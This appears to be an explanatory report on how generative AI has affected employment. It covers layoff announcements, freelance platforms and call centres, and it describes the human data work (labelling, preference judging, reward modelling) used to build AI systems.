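Executives know their own hiring plans, so some researchers ask them how AI has affected their firms. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, the surveyed firms widely used generative AI but saw only limited effects on employment and productivity. This fits the Danish results, but executives have to guess how many people their firms would have employed without AI. That makes small changes in recruitment hard to judge, particularly when each department makes its own hiring decisions.

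Surveys of adoption can also give very different figures without contradicting one another. The US Census Bureau asks companies about their use of AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, and surveys from before the spread of chatbots found fairly low use. The Danish figures are much higher, partly because they come from workers in highly exposed occupations. Counting workers instead of businesses can also change the result. If ten businesses with five employees each don't use AI and one with 950 employees does, only 9% of the businesses use AI, but 95% of the workers are employed by one that does.

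Using AI can also mean anything from asking a chatbot occasional questions to running AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which Wang and colleagues cite, 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39% said theirs was experimenting with them. Organisations expanding their use are more likely to see effects on jobs than those still experimenting, but a yes-or-no question about AI would not separate the two groups.

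### Announced layoffs that cite AI

News stories about jobs lost to AI often rely on monthly figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that companies pay to help dismissed staff find new work. It counts the job cuts employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). They cited AI for 20,992 of these, or 28%, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Market and economic conditions remained the most common reason, cited for a third of the cuts.

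Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 160% more than in the same period of 2025. That is about two thirds of the 214,218 cuts attributed to AI since tracking began in 2023.

AI's share of announced job cuts has grown partly because other cuts have fallen. AI accounted for 21% of the 692,510 cuts announced so far in 2026. Employers had announced 1,170,821 by the same point in 2025, when the government was cutting heavily. Government cuts have since fallen by 92%. If total cuts had stayed at the 2025 level, the same number of AI cuts would have been 12% of the total.

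The figures vary a lot from month to month. The table combines the latest data with two earlier reports from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, the *Challenger Report* (2025) for November 2025 and the *Challenger Report* (2026) for May.

| Month | Announced cuts citing AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 9% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | About 1,300 or fewer | 3% or less |
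| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

From June to October 2026 the average was about 6,700 a month, less than a fifth of the May figure. Companies' need for staff can't have changed that quickly, so a few large announcements probably explain most of the movement.

November appears to be an example. Procter & Gamble, the household goods company, said it would cut its manufacturing and distribution workforce by 20–30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, had the most of any state. If most of those cuts were the company's and the count attributes them to AI, one plan accounts for most of November's AI figure. Companies also used automation in factories and distribution long before ChatGPT.

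The count also includes all the cuts from a multi-year plan in a single month. A company that announces 15,000 job cuts in November 2026 and spreads them evenly until the end of 2030 removes about 300 jobs a month. It may later cancel some of the cuts, or make some by not replacing people who retire.

Announced AI cuts averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026. New claims for unemployment benefits were running at 181,000 a week in early December, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). That is roughly 780,000 a month, so AI cuts would equal less than 2% of new claims even if every cut led to a claim in the month it was announced. They are an even smaller share of all monthly job separations, because people who quit usually can't claim benefits and many people who lose a job don't claim them. Announced AI cuts for all of 2026 equal less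 than 0.1% of the roughly 165 million Americans in work.

### Do firms blame AI for other cuts?

Critics suspect some companies of blaming AI for job cuts they would have made anyway, a practice often called AI washing. Blaming AI lets a chief executive present the cuts as progress rather than admit that sales are poor. 24/7 Wall St. told investors that such cuts make AI a "margin lever", a way to raise profits, at older companies as well as technology firms.

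The evidence that companies falsely blame AI for job cuts is indirect. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues saw little effect on employment, and Danish firms that encouraged AI use didn't cut more jobs than others. The monthly totals also swing far more than the technology could explain. The headline of *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), an October article in the trade publication Human Resources Director, says the labour data don't support employers' explanations. None of this proves that a particular company gave a false reason. When AI cuts amount to less than 0.1% of jobs, most firms can truthfully report no effect while a few make large cuts because of AI.

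The same article reports advice from Challenger, Gray & Christmas and Lightcast, a company that analyses job advertisements, that a plan for AI layoffs must name the work that AI changes. This is a useful test of whether to believe an announcement. If an insurer says its software now processes 60% of simple claims, and cuts the claims team accordingly, outsiders can check that statement. Procter & Gamble has named the part of its business and a date, but its range of 20–30% by 2030 mostly describes what it expects to be able to automate.

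Job cuts made in the expectation that AI will soon do the work are hard to classify. AI is the reason for the decision, but it hasn't yet replaced the workers, and if the technology disappoints, the company may have to hire again. A company might also cut staff to pay for AI, which doesn't show that AI can do their jobs. Company announcements seldom distinguish between these cases.

Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, attributed November's increase to both the economy and AI. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), he also said that consumer goods makers and insurers, not just technology companies, were now citing AI. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate, a large insurer, is among the companies tying job cuts to AI. The spread beyond technology is somewhat better evidence of a real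 change than more cuts at technology firms, which have the pandemic boom to reverse and AI products to sell. Insurers also employ many people to read and write documents, which AI does well.

### Hires that nobody announces

Announcements also miss job losses that AI does cause. A call centre with high turnover, for example, could easily shrink by not replacing people who leave. It would have dismissed nobody, so those losses wouldn't appear in the Challenger figures.

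Silicon Canals, a technology news site, describes slower hiring as a decision that many managers can make separately, as each finds that the team copes without another junior. American payroll records and studies by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger and others all suggest that this is the main way young people have lost out. If that is right, layoff announcements miss the most important part of AI's effect, whatever reasons companies give for the layoffs.

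The two errors don't cancel out in any predictable way. AI washing adds cuts to the count that AI didn't cause, mostly at large companies that make public announcements. The count also misses jobs lost to unannounced hiring freezes, which happen at firms of every size and mainly affect people early in their careers. Correcting both errors would require company records of why each post was cut, as well as records of posts that nobody advertised.

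Companies can also save money by cutting freelancers and outside contractors. If a publisher stops commissioning illustrations or a bank ends its contract with an overseas call centre, the company's own payroll stays the same and it has no layoffs to announce.

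## Freelance platforms and call centres

A company can stop using a freelance copywriter by not ordering the next article, with no dismissal, severance pay or approval from a personnel department. If AI is taking over paid work, the losses should therefore appear first among people who sell single tasks or work under short contracts.

Suppose two online shops each need 50 product descriptions a month. One employs a marketing assistant who spends a quarter of the week writing them, and the other pays a freelancer $20 for each. Then a chatbot starts writing descriptions that both shops find good enough. The assistant still has three quarters of a job, and the shop will probably find something to fill the rest. The freelancer immediately loses $1,000 a month. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* similarly argues that early uses of AI may not show up in employment statistics, because ordinary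 jobs combine many tasks, from email to meetings, under contracts that change slowly.

### Freelance work in the first year of ChatGPT

The earliest studies cover the months after ChatGPT's release, when the chatbot was far weaker than it is now. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelance marketplaces, from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected occupations, such as data entry. After ChatGPT's release, the first group got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than if it had followed the second group's trend. The average freelancer in the data earned around $200 a month on Upwork, so the loss was about $10 a month.

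They repeated the comparison for the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, which appeared in the spring and summer of 2022. Designers and artists lost 2.1% of their jobs and 5.2% of their earnings. A similar result for different workers at a different time makes coincidence less likely. However, *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of Kenyan freelancers, cites research that found less disruption to image work. The most successful freelancers lost at least as much as the others.

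In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) counted job posts instead of earnings. They grouped 1.39 million posts on a large platform, from July 2021 to July 2023, by the skills clients requested. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing, software and engineering had fallen by 21% relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work. Posts for image work fell by 17% after image generators were released. The remaining posts were more complex and better paid, but each attracted about 9% more applications, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*.

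Posts for data entry, audio and video work also fell, so AI doesn't explain the whole decline in writing and software posts. But posts fell more for the kinds of work that people searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT", which is harder to explain by a general slump.

The 21% and the 2% are compatible because the studies measured different things. Hui and colleagues could see only freelancers who still had a profile in April 2023. If 100 writers share 100 jobs a month, the number of jobs falls to 79, and 19 writers close their accounts, the 81 who stay have about 2.5% fewer jobs each, even though total work has shrunk by 21%. Job posts are also an imperfect measure of work. On the platform Demirci and colleagues studied, clients filled as few as a quarter of them.

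In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 3 million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 kinds of work. They then classed each kind as work ChatGPT could replace, could help with, or didn't affect. Total demand rose after ChatGPT's release, but posts for replaceable work fell by 7%, or by 25% relative to unaffected work, which was growing.

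| Type of work | Change in posts relative to less affected work | Study |
|---|---|---|
| "About us" pages | −59% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| Property descriptions | −52% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| All writing | −30% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Western European translation | −23% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| Software, apps and websites | −21% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Graphic design | −18% | Demirci and colleagues |
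| Machine learning | +24% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| AI chatbots | +179% | Teutloff and colleagues |

The fall in demand for replaceable work was concentrated in jobs lasting one to three weeks, as one would expect if AI first affects the work clients can most easily stop buying. Demand for work ChatGPT could help with didn't change significantly on average, but clients posted fewer such jobs for novices. They may now be giving the simpler parts to their own junior staff, who can do more with AI.

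### What has happened since

Later studies find that the market has kept moving away from routine writing. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* summarises a paper by Ryan Stevens that tracked American companies' spending through Ramp, a business payments firm. The share going to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. More than half of the businesses that used them in 2022 had stopped by then. The firms that had relied on freelancers most added only about three cents of AI spending for each dollar they cut from freelance spending.

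Over the same period, AI companies' share of these firms' spending rose from zero to nearly 3%. This gain was almost six times the share that freelance sites lost, so most of the AI spending must have replaced something else or bought something new. The starting date exaggerates the freelance sites' decline, because late 2021 was the height of the pandemic hiring boom. A firm that leaves Upwork may also still pay the same freelancer directly.

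*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared what people do with ChatGPT and what clients request on Upwork. Activities more common in ChatGPT tended to lose share on Upwork, but the pattern held for only 43 of 63 categories. Content writing declined most clearly, with posts falling more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Over the following year, mobile app development's share of all posts rose by 2.3 percentage points and video's by 1.4, while web development's fell by 2.0. Data entry also lost share, although researchers had used it as a comparison group in 2023 because they thought AI would hardly affect it.

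Their report also has the best evidence of new demand. Clients who ask for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI's output, offer project budgets 52% higher than other clients do for the same category of work in the same month. When they pay by the hour, they buy 41% more hours per contract, at an hourly rate only 1.5% higher.

None of this shows that AI has increased freelance work overall. If a platform's posts fall from 1,000 to 800 and one category's share rises from 10% to 12%, that category still falls from 100 posts to 96. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit from the idea that AI creates work for people, but the researchers say their data can't establish how far AI replaces freelancers.

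Upwork (2026) reports, from its own figures, that work in which experts use AI in an established profession grew by 72% in a year, and earnings from it rose by 22%. Contracts for simpler creative work with AI, such as generating images, grew by 90%, but pay per contract fell by 13%. Total pay for this simpler work therefore rose by about 65% (1.90 × 0.87), but a freelancer who did the same number of contracts as the year before earned less.

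Price has also become more important elsewhere on the site. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, analysed 2.26 million Upwork contracts up to March 2026 to measure how well a freelancer's education, experience and reviews predicted the number of contracts won. In the work most exposed to AI, these credentials lost about 8% of their predictive weight relative to unexposed work, while the freelancer's hourly rate gained about 1%. Cheaper freelancers won more of the contracts, and the effect was largest at the end of the period. This fits the early finding that AI didn't protect top freelancers. If a novice with a chatbot can produce nearly the same text, clients have less reason to pay for an expert.

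A study of 312,143 freelancers, described by Knowledge at Wharton, found that many responded to ChatGPT by bidding for different work, while newcomers joined the platform and increased competition. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers who use generative AI in their work, notes that their clients are mostly in wealthier countries and that there are far more people looking for work than jobs on offer.

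These markets give early warning of AI's effects on work, but the size of those effects can't be carried over to ordinary jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that freelance platforms react quickly because they have high turnover and little regulation. They are also small. Demirci and colleagues cite an estimate that 2.3 million people worldwide worked full-time through such platforms in 2020.

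### Call centres

Call-centre agents usually have an employer and a salary, but many work for an outsourcing firm whose client can end the contract. The Star's *Lacking job security, Filipino call centre workers face AI threat* (2024) quotes a campaigner, Cabalona, as saying that Philippine firms summarily dismiss staff when the client no longer wants them. The client is therefore in much the same position as a buyer of freelance articles, although it buys in larger quantities.

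*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, an American workforce data firm, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has now fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, and the latest fall was the steepest. Before then, it had never fallen year on year in the firm's data, which start in 2009. The decline so far is much smaller than the one predicted by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. He said in July 2025 that some categories of job would be totally gone and gave customer support as the clearest example, according to HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*.

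The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Timing alone is weak evidence, but Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two grew together before ChatGPT, but since then call centres have stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing, so a general slump in office jobs doesn't explain the difference.

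Of the people in these countries who moved out of call centres, 10.8% went into technical support, customer success (helping clients to use a product) or software and data jobs, where median pay is 7–13% higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. The International Labour Organization, which Revelio Labs cites, warns that in poorer countries the jobs most exposed to automation are often the office jobs that give women and young people a way into secure work.

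Figures from the Philippines seem to contradict this. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist JC Punongbayan, cites the industry association's figures showing that contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7%, bringing the total to 1.68 million.

Both can be true, partly because work can move between countries. If 1,000 agents are split evenly between rich and poorer countries, and the rich countries lose 75 jobs while the poorer ones gain 22, total employment falls by 5.3%. AI may encourage such moves. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when software smooths over language differences.

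Moving work abroad can't be the whole explanation, though, since Revelio Labs found that call centres in middle-income countries had stalled or shrunk as well. The Philippine figure also includes back-office work, so a firm that drops 100 phone agents and hires 160 people to process medical claims adds 60 to the total. The Philippine count ends in 2025, before the steepest fall in the worldwide data, which came in 2026. Punongbayan adds that employment might have grown faster without AI, which an industry total can't show.

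The association has cut its 2028 target for the whole industry from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million at best. AI may be only part of the reason. The old target would have required growth of about 9.6% a year, while the new one requires about 4%, close to what the industry achieved in 2025. Punongbayan sees the cut partly as a correction of an ambitious forecast. American proposals to keep call centres in the United States could also make clients postpone expansion in the Philippines.

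Falling employment doesn't prove that AI is responsible, either. Jamaica's outsourcing sector has lost a third of its jobs in two years and now has about 40,000, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). The president of the industry's association blamed low productivity, a shortage of workers and Hurricane Melissa. The hurricane struck in October 2025, more than a year into the decline, so it can explain only the later losses. The association also has to attract foreign clients, which gives it little reason to tell them that a chatbot could do the work.

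Whether the worldwide fall continues depends on demand. *Where will call center workers go* argues that the number of calls is more or less fixed, and that people cost $2–10 a call while AI will cost pennies. In terms of Bessen's formula, demand responds weakly to price, so cheaper calls mean fewer agents. The article also notes that some companies dismissed their agents and soon rehired them because customers prefer dealing with people. This is a reason to expect a slower decline, but not necessarily a smaller one, because chatbots are still improving.

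### From support work to data work

Some firms losing support work to AI also sell the human work used to develop and run it. TP, the French call-centre operator formerly called Teleperformance, lists customer service, content moderation (which it calls "trust and safety") and an AI data service on its website. Revelio Labs reports that TP aims to save €150–170 million a year through AI and cost cuts. One company can therefore need fewer people to answer calls and more people to prepare data for AI, possibly in the same country.

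A list of services doesn't show how many people do each kind of work or whether anyone moves between them. Filipino call-centre agents may find it hard to move into AI work. Cabalona said that firms train them to speak well and empathise with callers, which leaves a large gap between them and people who can label data or train AI. Punongbayan names supervising automated processes as one of the country's opportunities, but says that it requires specialist knowledge and judgement. Agents with years of experience calming angry customers have the judgement but may lack the specialist knowledge.

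Freelancers may find it easier to switch to data work. Upwork treats data annotation and labelling as one of eight kinds of AI work, so a writer in Nairobi who loses article commissions can bid for labelling jobs on the same site. If that happens, a data work job replaces a writing job on the platform, but the two may differ greatly in hours and pay.

Employment records would often miss such a change. Revelio Labs doesn't list data work among the main destinations of former call-centre workers, but about 39% of movers went to jobs it doesn't name. Some of them may now be labelling data. Other call-centre workers could have started data work without leaving their employer. If an outsourcing firm in Manila moved 50 people from answering calls to rating a chatbot's answers, its headcount would stay the same even though 50 data work jobs had replaced 50 support jobs.

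## How human work goes into an AI system

A call-centre agent who starts rating a chatbot's answers is doing one of several kinds of data work. In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) sort these kinds by their purpose in an AI system. In 2018 they surveyed 908 workers on a French platform for small online tasks, and they also interviewed workers, platform owners and clients.

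Before training, people prepare data by producing examples for a model to learn from, such as recordings of five ways to ask about the weather, or by labeling existing examples. Once the system is working, people verify its output. One transcriber spent six months listening to short clips of what people had said to a virtual assistant and correcting the software's transcripts. People also impersonate AI systems by doing tasks that customers believe the software is doing.

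*A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) classifies the organisations that arrange the work. It draws on a decade of fieldwork and on visits to Sama, an outsourcing firm with offices in Kenya and Uganda.

| Who organises the work | Online contractors | Staff on the premises |
|---|---|---|
| Outside firm with many services | Amazon Mechanical Turk | General outsourcing firm |
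| Outside firm specialising in AI data | Hive AI | Sama, CloudFactory |
| The AI company itself | Microsoft's UHRS platform | In-house staff |

The way a client gets the work done affects the quality of the data. An outsourcing firm can train its staff, ask the client about cases the instructions don't cover and redo poor work. On a general platform, the client usually has to check the results and can't send them back.

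Researchers disagree about whether social media moderators are data workers. Muldoon and colleagues exclude them, but *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, by Pidoux and colleagues, includes them because moderators' decisions also train automatic filters. Including them could greatly change any count of data workers. Of the 81 African workers Pidoux and colleagues surveyed, 78 were moderators.

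### Newer tasks

Chatbots have created demand for work that was rare when Tubaro and colleagues did their survey. Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which uses research by the consultancy Oxford Economics, describes people comparing a model's answers and judging their accuracy, tone and possible harm. Others write the rules for scoring answers. Specialists in subjects such as law and medicine write difficult problems with answers that others can check. Some workers record what they do at a computer, such as finding a fault in a program, so that AI agents can learn the order of the steps. A robot meant to fold laundry would need similar recordings of people folding it.

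Most of these tasks are still preparation or verification, but they take longer and require more knowledge than sorting pictures. They are also harder to check, because competent people can disagree about which of two answers is better.

### A driver-assistance camera

A camera that helps a car brake for pedestrians learns from pictures in which people have marked pedestrians. The carmaker or a supplier records street scenes, and staff or software choose which pictures to label, ideally from many kinds of scene. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from companies and research institutes in Europe about problems with such data. One said most datasets contain sunny scenes, so the models struggle in rain or at night.

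An annotator at an outsourcing firm or on a platform then draws a rectangle around each pedestrian. Some clients want an outline that follows the person's edges to the pixel. According to Tubaro and colleagues, these outlines cost clients a few dollars a picture, compared with less than ten cents for rectangles.

Engineers score a rectangle by dividing the area it shares with a trusted one by the total area the two cover. Suppose both are 40 pixels wide and 100 high, but the one being scored is 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 3,000 square pixels and cover 5,000, so the score is 0.6. If it is 20 pixels too far, the score falls to 0.33. A score of at least 0.5 commonly counts as a match.

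Other people then check the label. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) measured how long this takes for pictures from KITTI, a public collection of street scenes. They split the check into questions that could be answered in about three seconds, and asked 11 people each question.

| Task | Answers per rectangle | Seconds of work per rectangle |
|---|---|---|
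| Draw the rectangle | None | 44 |
| Ask whether it shows a pedestrian | 11 | 38 |
| Ask whether it shows a real person, and what the person is doing | 22 | 57 |
| Ask both questions, with extra answers for disputed rectangles | 33 on average | 78 |

Checking takes nearly two thirds of the time when it includes both questions and the extra answers. The answers produce a probability rather than a yes or no. If 10 of 11 people say that the figure is a real person, and 9 of 11 say that the person is standing or walking, the probability that the figure is a pedestrian is 10/11 × 9/11, or about 0.74. When people answered only the single question, they introduced several hundred new errors.

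Outsourcing firms usually use fewer people to check labels. At Sama, quality analysts, many of them former annotators, reviewed the labels, and clients could audit them and send them back. Every project had to reach at least 95% accuracy, and some self-driving car projects had to reach 98–99%.

The hardest cases go to someone with more authority. An expert told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators couldn't tell whether to mark a pedestrian on a scooter. Another described a list of categories from the United States that didn't include trams. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), reviewers had to decide whether two overlapping rectangles marked one vehicle twice or a van beside a car. Sama's staff send the client cases they can't resolve, and the client's answer can become a new rule.

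Instructions can lose detail as they pass from the carmaker through its suppliers to the annotators. One expert in Saeeda and colleagues' study complained of guidelines 140 pages long. Another said annotators often don't know what the labels are for, and say they "could do it better" if they did.

The developer's engineers train the model, and data workers usually have no part in it. The engineers hold back some of the labelled pictures to test whether the model finds the pedestrians in them. Once the system is on the road, it encounters scenes unlike those it was trained on. People examine its mistakes and correct its predictions. The corrected pictures become new training data, so this stage combines verification with preparation.

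Old labels need correcting too. Counting only clear cases, Penquitt and colleagues found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels in their KITTI pictures were missing or inaccurate. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), a manual check of 97 KITTI pictures increased the number of rectangles from 566 to 955. Part of the increase comes from different rules, since the original labellers could leave some areas of a picture unmarked. Error rates vary between datasets. In *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (2026), software found errors in 2.18% of the labels in a railway dataset that people had already inspected, though it looked only for errors detectable without the images.

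### A chatbot

A chatbot starts as a model that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict the next word. To make it answer like an assistant, the developer needs examples. A data worker reads a request, such as a question about a rent dispute, and writes the answer a good assistant would give. A reviewer checks the answer against the client's guidelines, and the developer then trains the model to imitate the answers. Many of the writers have degrees; in the Oxford Economics survey of 914 Americans on Outlier, a platform that Scale AI runs, 84% had at least a bachelor's.

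Next, the model produces two answers to the same request and a person chooses the better one. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a public dataset of 10,461 such comparisons. Four people from a pool of 227 judged each pair, two with a graduate degree in the subject and two ordinary platform workers. About a quarter of the judgments were ties.

These tasks can be slow. In *Cheems* (2025), a Chinese project, 29 professional annotators each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, and could look up facts. At that pace, the four judgments on each of the 10,461 pairs would take one person about 8,400 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. The true figure is probably lower, because comparing two answers should be quicker than comparing three.

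Developers measure how well annotators agree because preferences have no correct answer to check them against. In the Chinese project, two annotators worked separately on each prompt and had to reach 90% agreement. They discussed any differences and referred those they couldn't settle to the algorithm's developers.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), another public dataset, three to five people judged each pair of answers, and the researchers kept the three judgments that were closest together. If five people rated how much better the second answer was at 3, 3, 2, 0 and −2 points, the researchers would keep 3, 3 and 2. They left a pair out of training if even the closest three differed by more than two points. This makes the data more consistent but discards the views of people who may have had good reasons to disagree.

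People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. They were more consistent when they had called one answer much better (74%) than slightly better (59%). The sample was small, and the task was unusual because the answers drew on what the chatbot remembered about a user.

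The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score. If the scores of two answers are a and b, a common formula for the probability that people prefer the first is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(b−a))

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability that people prefer the first answer is about 73%. If people chose the second answer, training lowers the first score and raises the second. Engineers test the reward model on comparisons it hasn't seen, counting how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred.

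The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step takes hardly any human work, so a few thousand comparisons can guide training on millions of answers, and demand for this kind of data work needn't grow in line with chatbot use. The reward model also picks up its raters' preferences. If they tend to prefer long answers, the chatbot will learn to write long ones, and the developer will need new comparisons to correct it.

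Some projects ask annotators to explain their preferences. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students wrote criteria for judging an answer and then compared answers against them. The researchers removed 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators couldn't agree on the better answer, so more than a third of the annotated samples went unused.

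Before release, testers try to make the chatbot misbehave, for example by getting it to give instructions for violence. This is called red teaming. For each attempt, the tester records whether the chatbot gave a harmful answer. Other people keep assessing the chatbot after release. They often judge whether an answer is correct, which is a firmer standard than preference, but they still disagree. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), researchers hired experts through Surge AI, a data supplier, and had three people judge whether each answer was correct. All three agreed in 61% of cases, and in 75% after the researchers improved the instructions.

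### People standing in for the software

Julie Desk, a French start-up, sold an assistant that arranged meetings by email. Tubaro and colleagues quote a 2016 account by its founder, who said the team answered every request by hand for eight months to learn the common patterns, which data scientists then turned into software. The software later got 80% of requests right, but an operator still approved every reply before it went out.

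In a business like this, human work falls by a smaller percentage than the share of requests the software gets right. Suppose that answering a request by hand takes five minutes and approving a good draft takes one. A hundred requests used to take 500 minutes. If the software gets 80 right and a person redoes the other 20, the work takes 180 minutes, which is 64% less.

Google Duplex, an assistant that books restaurant tables by phone, also relied on people. In May 2019, people made as many as a quarter of its calls, according to a press report that Tubaro and colleagues cite. They see this partly as a way to train the assistant, since each call a person handles can give it an example to learn from.

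Cases of companies presenting human work as AI are harder to verify. A student told Tubaro and colleagues about an internship at a travel start-up that advertised automatic recommendations but sent all the work to people in Madagascar. In 2019, the investment firm MMC Ventures looked at 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe and found evidence of AI in about 60%. Many of the others may have used ordinary software rather than hidden workers. All these cases predate current language models, which could probably do much of the work, so they are poor evidence of how common the practice is now.

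### From the developer to the worker

A few developers buy most of the data work for chatbots. Scale AI names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and xAI as the main customers. These developers seldom name their suppliers. Silva used public documents to trace suppliers in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for SOMO, an organisation that investigates large companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia used at least 30 between them, and Amazon alone appeared to use 18. The list is probably incomplete, because Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to name their suppliers.

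Data suppliers often recruit under another name, as Scale AI does with Outlier, so workers may know the platform but not the company that wants the data. Microsoft's UHRS platform gets workers through other firms, such as Appen and Clickworker, which adds another contract between the buyer and the worker. Workers often can't tell from a task what it is for. Tubaro and colleagues interviewed a man who drew circles round tomatoes in pictures of salads and had no idea why, although another worker guessed that the pictures were for a nutrition app. A data worker told a researcher at ADM+S, an Australian research centre, that data workers do the manual work while others "get the credit for the intelligence".

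Outsourcing firms can hide data work behind other job titles. Pidoux and colleagues mapped 17 firms that use African data workers across 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Ten of the firms have operations in Africa. The researchers relied on workers' knowledge because firms change their names and conceal what they do. Some firms describe their business only as call-centre services, and their contracts may use the title "customer service representative" for someone who also labels data and moderates content. Confidentiality agreements make such arrangements harder to discover. Of the 63 workers who answered a question about problems at work, 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements.

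The contracts also make it unclear who the employer is. Of the people Pidoux and colleagues surveyed, 15 said they had worked for Facebook or its owner, Meta, but 11 of them also named an outsourcing firm. When data workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have replied that the supplier is responsible. This is a reasonable starting point, since a customer doesn't normally employ its supplier's staff. But Silva argues that these customers have far more control than most, because one of them can provide between 14% and 48% of a supplier's revenue.

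Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024. Appen cut at least 100 employees, and Silva could not find out how many contractors lost work. Google said it would move the work to other suppliers, so Appen's losses alone would exaggerate the fall in data work. Outsiders cannot calculate the net effect without knowing who the new suppliers are and how many people they hired.

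The chain can cross several borders. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) describes the pressure that AI puts on both natural resources and workers, much of it far from the countries that lead the industry. Argentina supplies the United States with both lithium for batteries and data work. Madagascar exports nickel and cobalt, mainly to Japan and South Korea, and data work to France. Tubaro describes these flows but does not measure them, because official statistics have no clear category for AI or data work.

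Argentine workers usually join foreign platforms directly and keep another job, so a local employer provides the social protection that the platform doesn't. In Madagascar, where home internet access is expensive, small local companies take on work for French clients. The clients either manage the process themselves or hand supervision to contractors in North Africa. Some of the local companies are informal and began when one worker passed tasks on to family and friends. One platform account can therefore represent the work of several people the client doesn't know about.

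## How many people do data work

There is no official count of the world's data workers, partly because some of them share accounts. Suppose a teacher in Nairobi labels pictures for ten hours a week on two platforms, using a cousin's account on one of them. Kenya's labour survey would record this person as a teacher, the platforms would record two contractors (the teacher and the cousin), and the tax office might have no record of the work.

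Labour surveys often miss people who earn money online because most of them do it on the side. *How Many Online Workers are there in the World* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021) adds that many workers may not declare small earnings, and that most platforms don't have to report what they pay. The World Bank's 2023 report *Working Without Borders* says that surveys may group online gig workers with day labourers and the self-employed. The client may also be in another country, out of reach of the local statistics office, and platforms treat detailed figures as commercial secrets.

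Platforms advertise how many accounts they have, but this can differ from the number of people working. In the surveys that Kässi and colleagues used, workers were active on 1.83 platforms on average, so adding up platforms counts many people more than once. Account sharing has the opposite effect, and 21% of respondents had shared an account or passed online work to other people. Double counting can also happen within a single platform, since someone who joins Microsoft's UHRS through Clickworker, Appen and OneForma can be counted as three workers. SOMO linked Google and Microsoft to 15 suppliers each, which creates many opportunities for this error.

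Counting platform accounts also misses some workers. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) points to contractors that negotiate large deals with clients and hire teams to carry them out. Those teams never appear on an open platform, so the workforce is larger than the number of registered users on the best-known sites.

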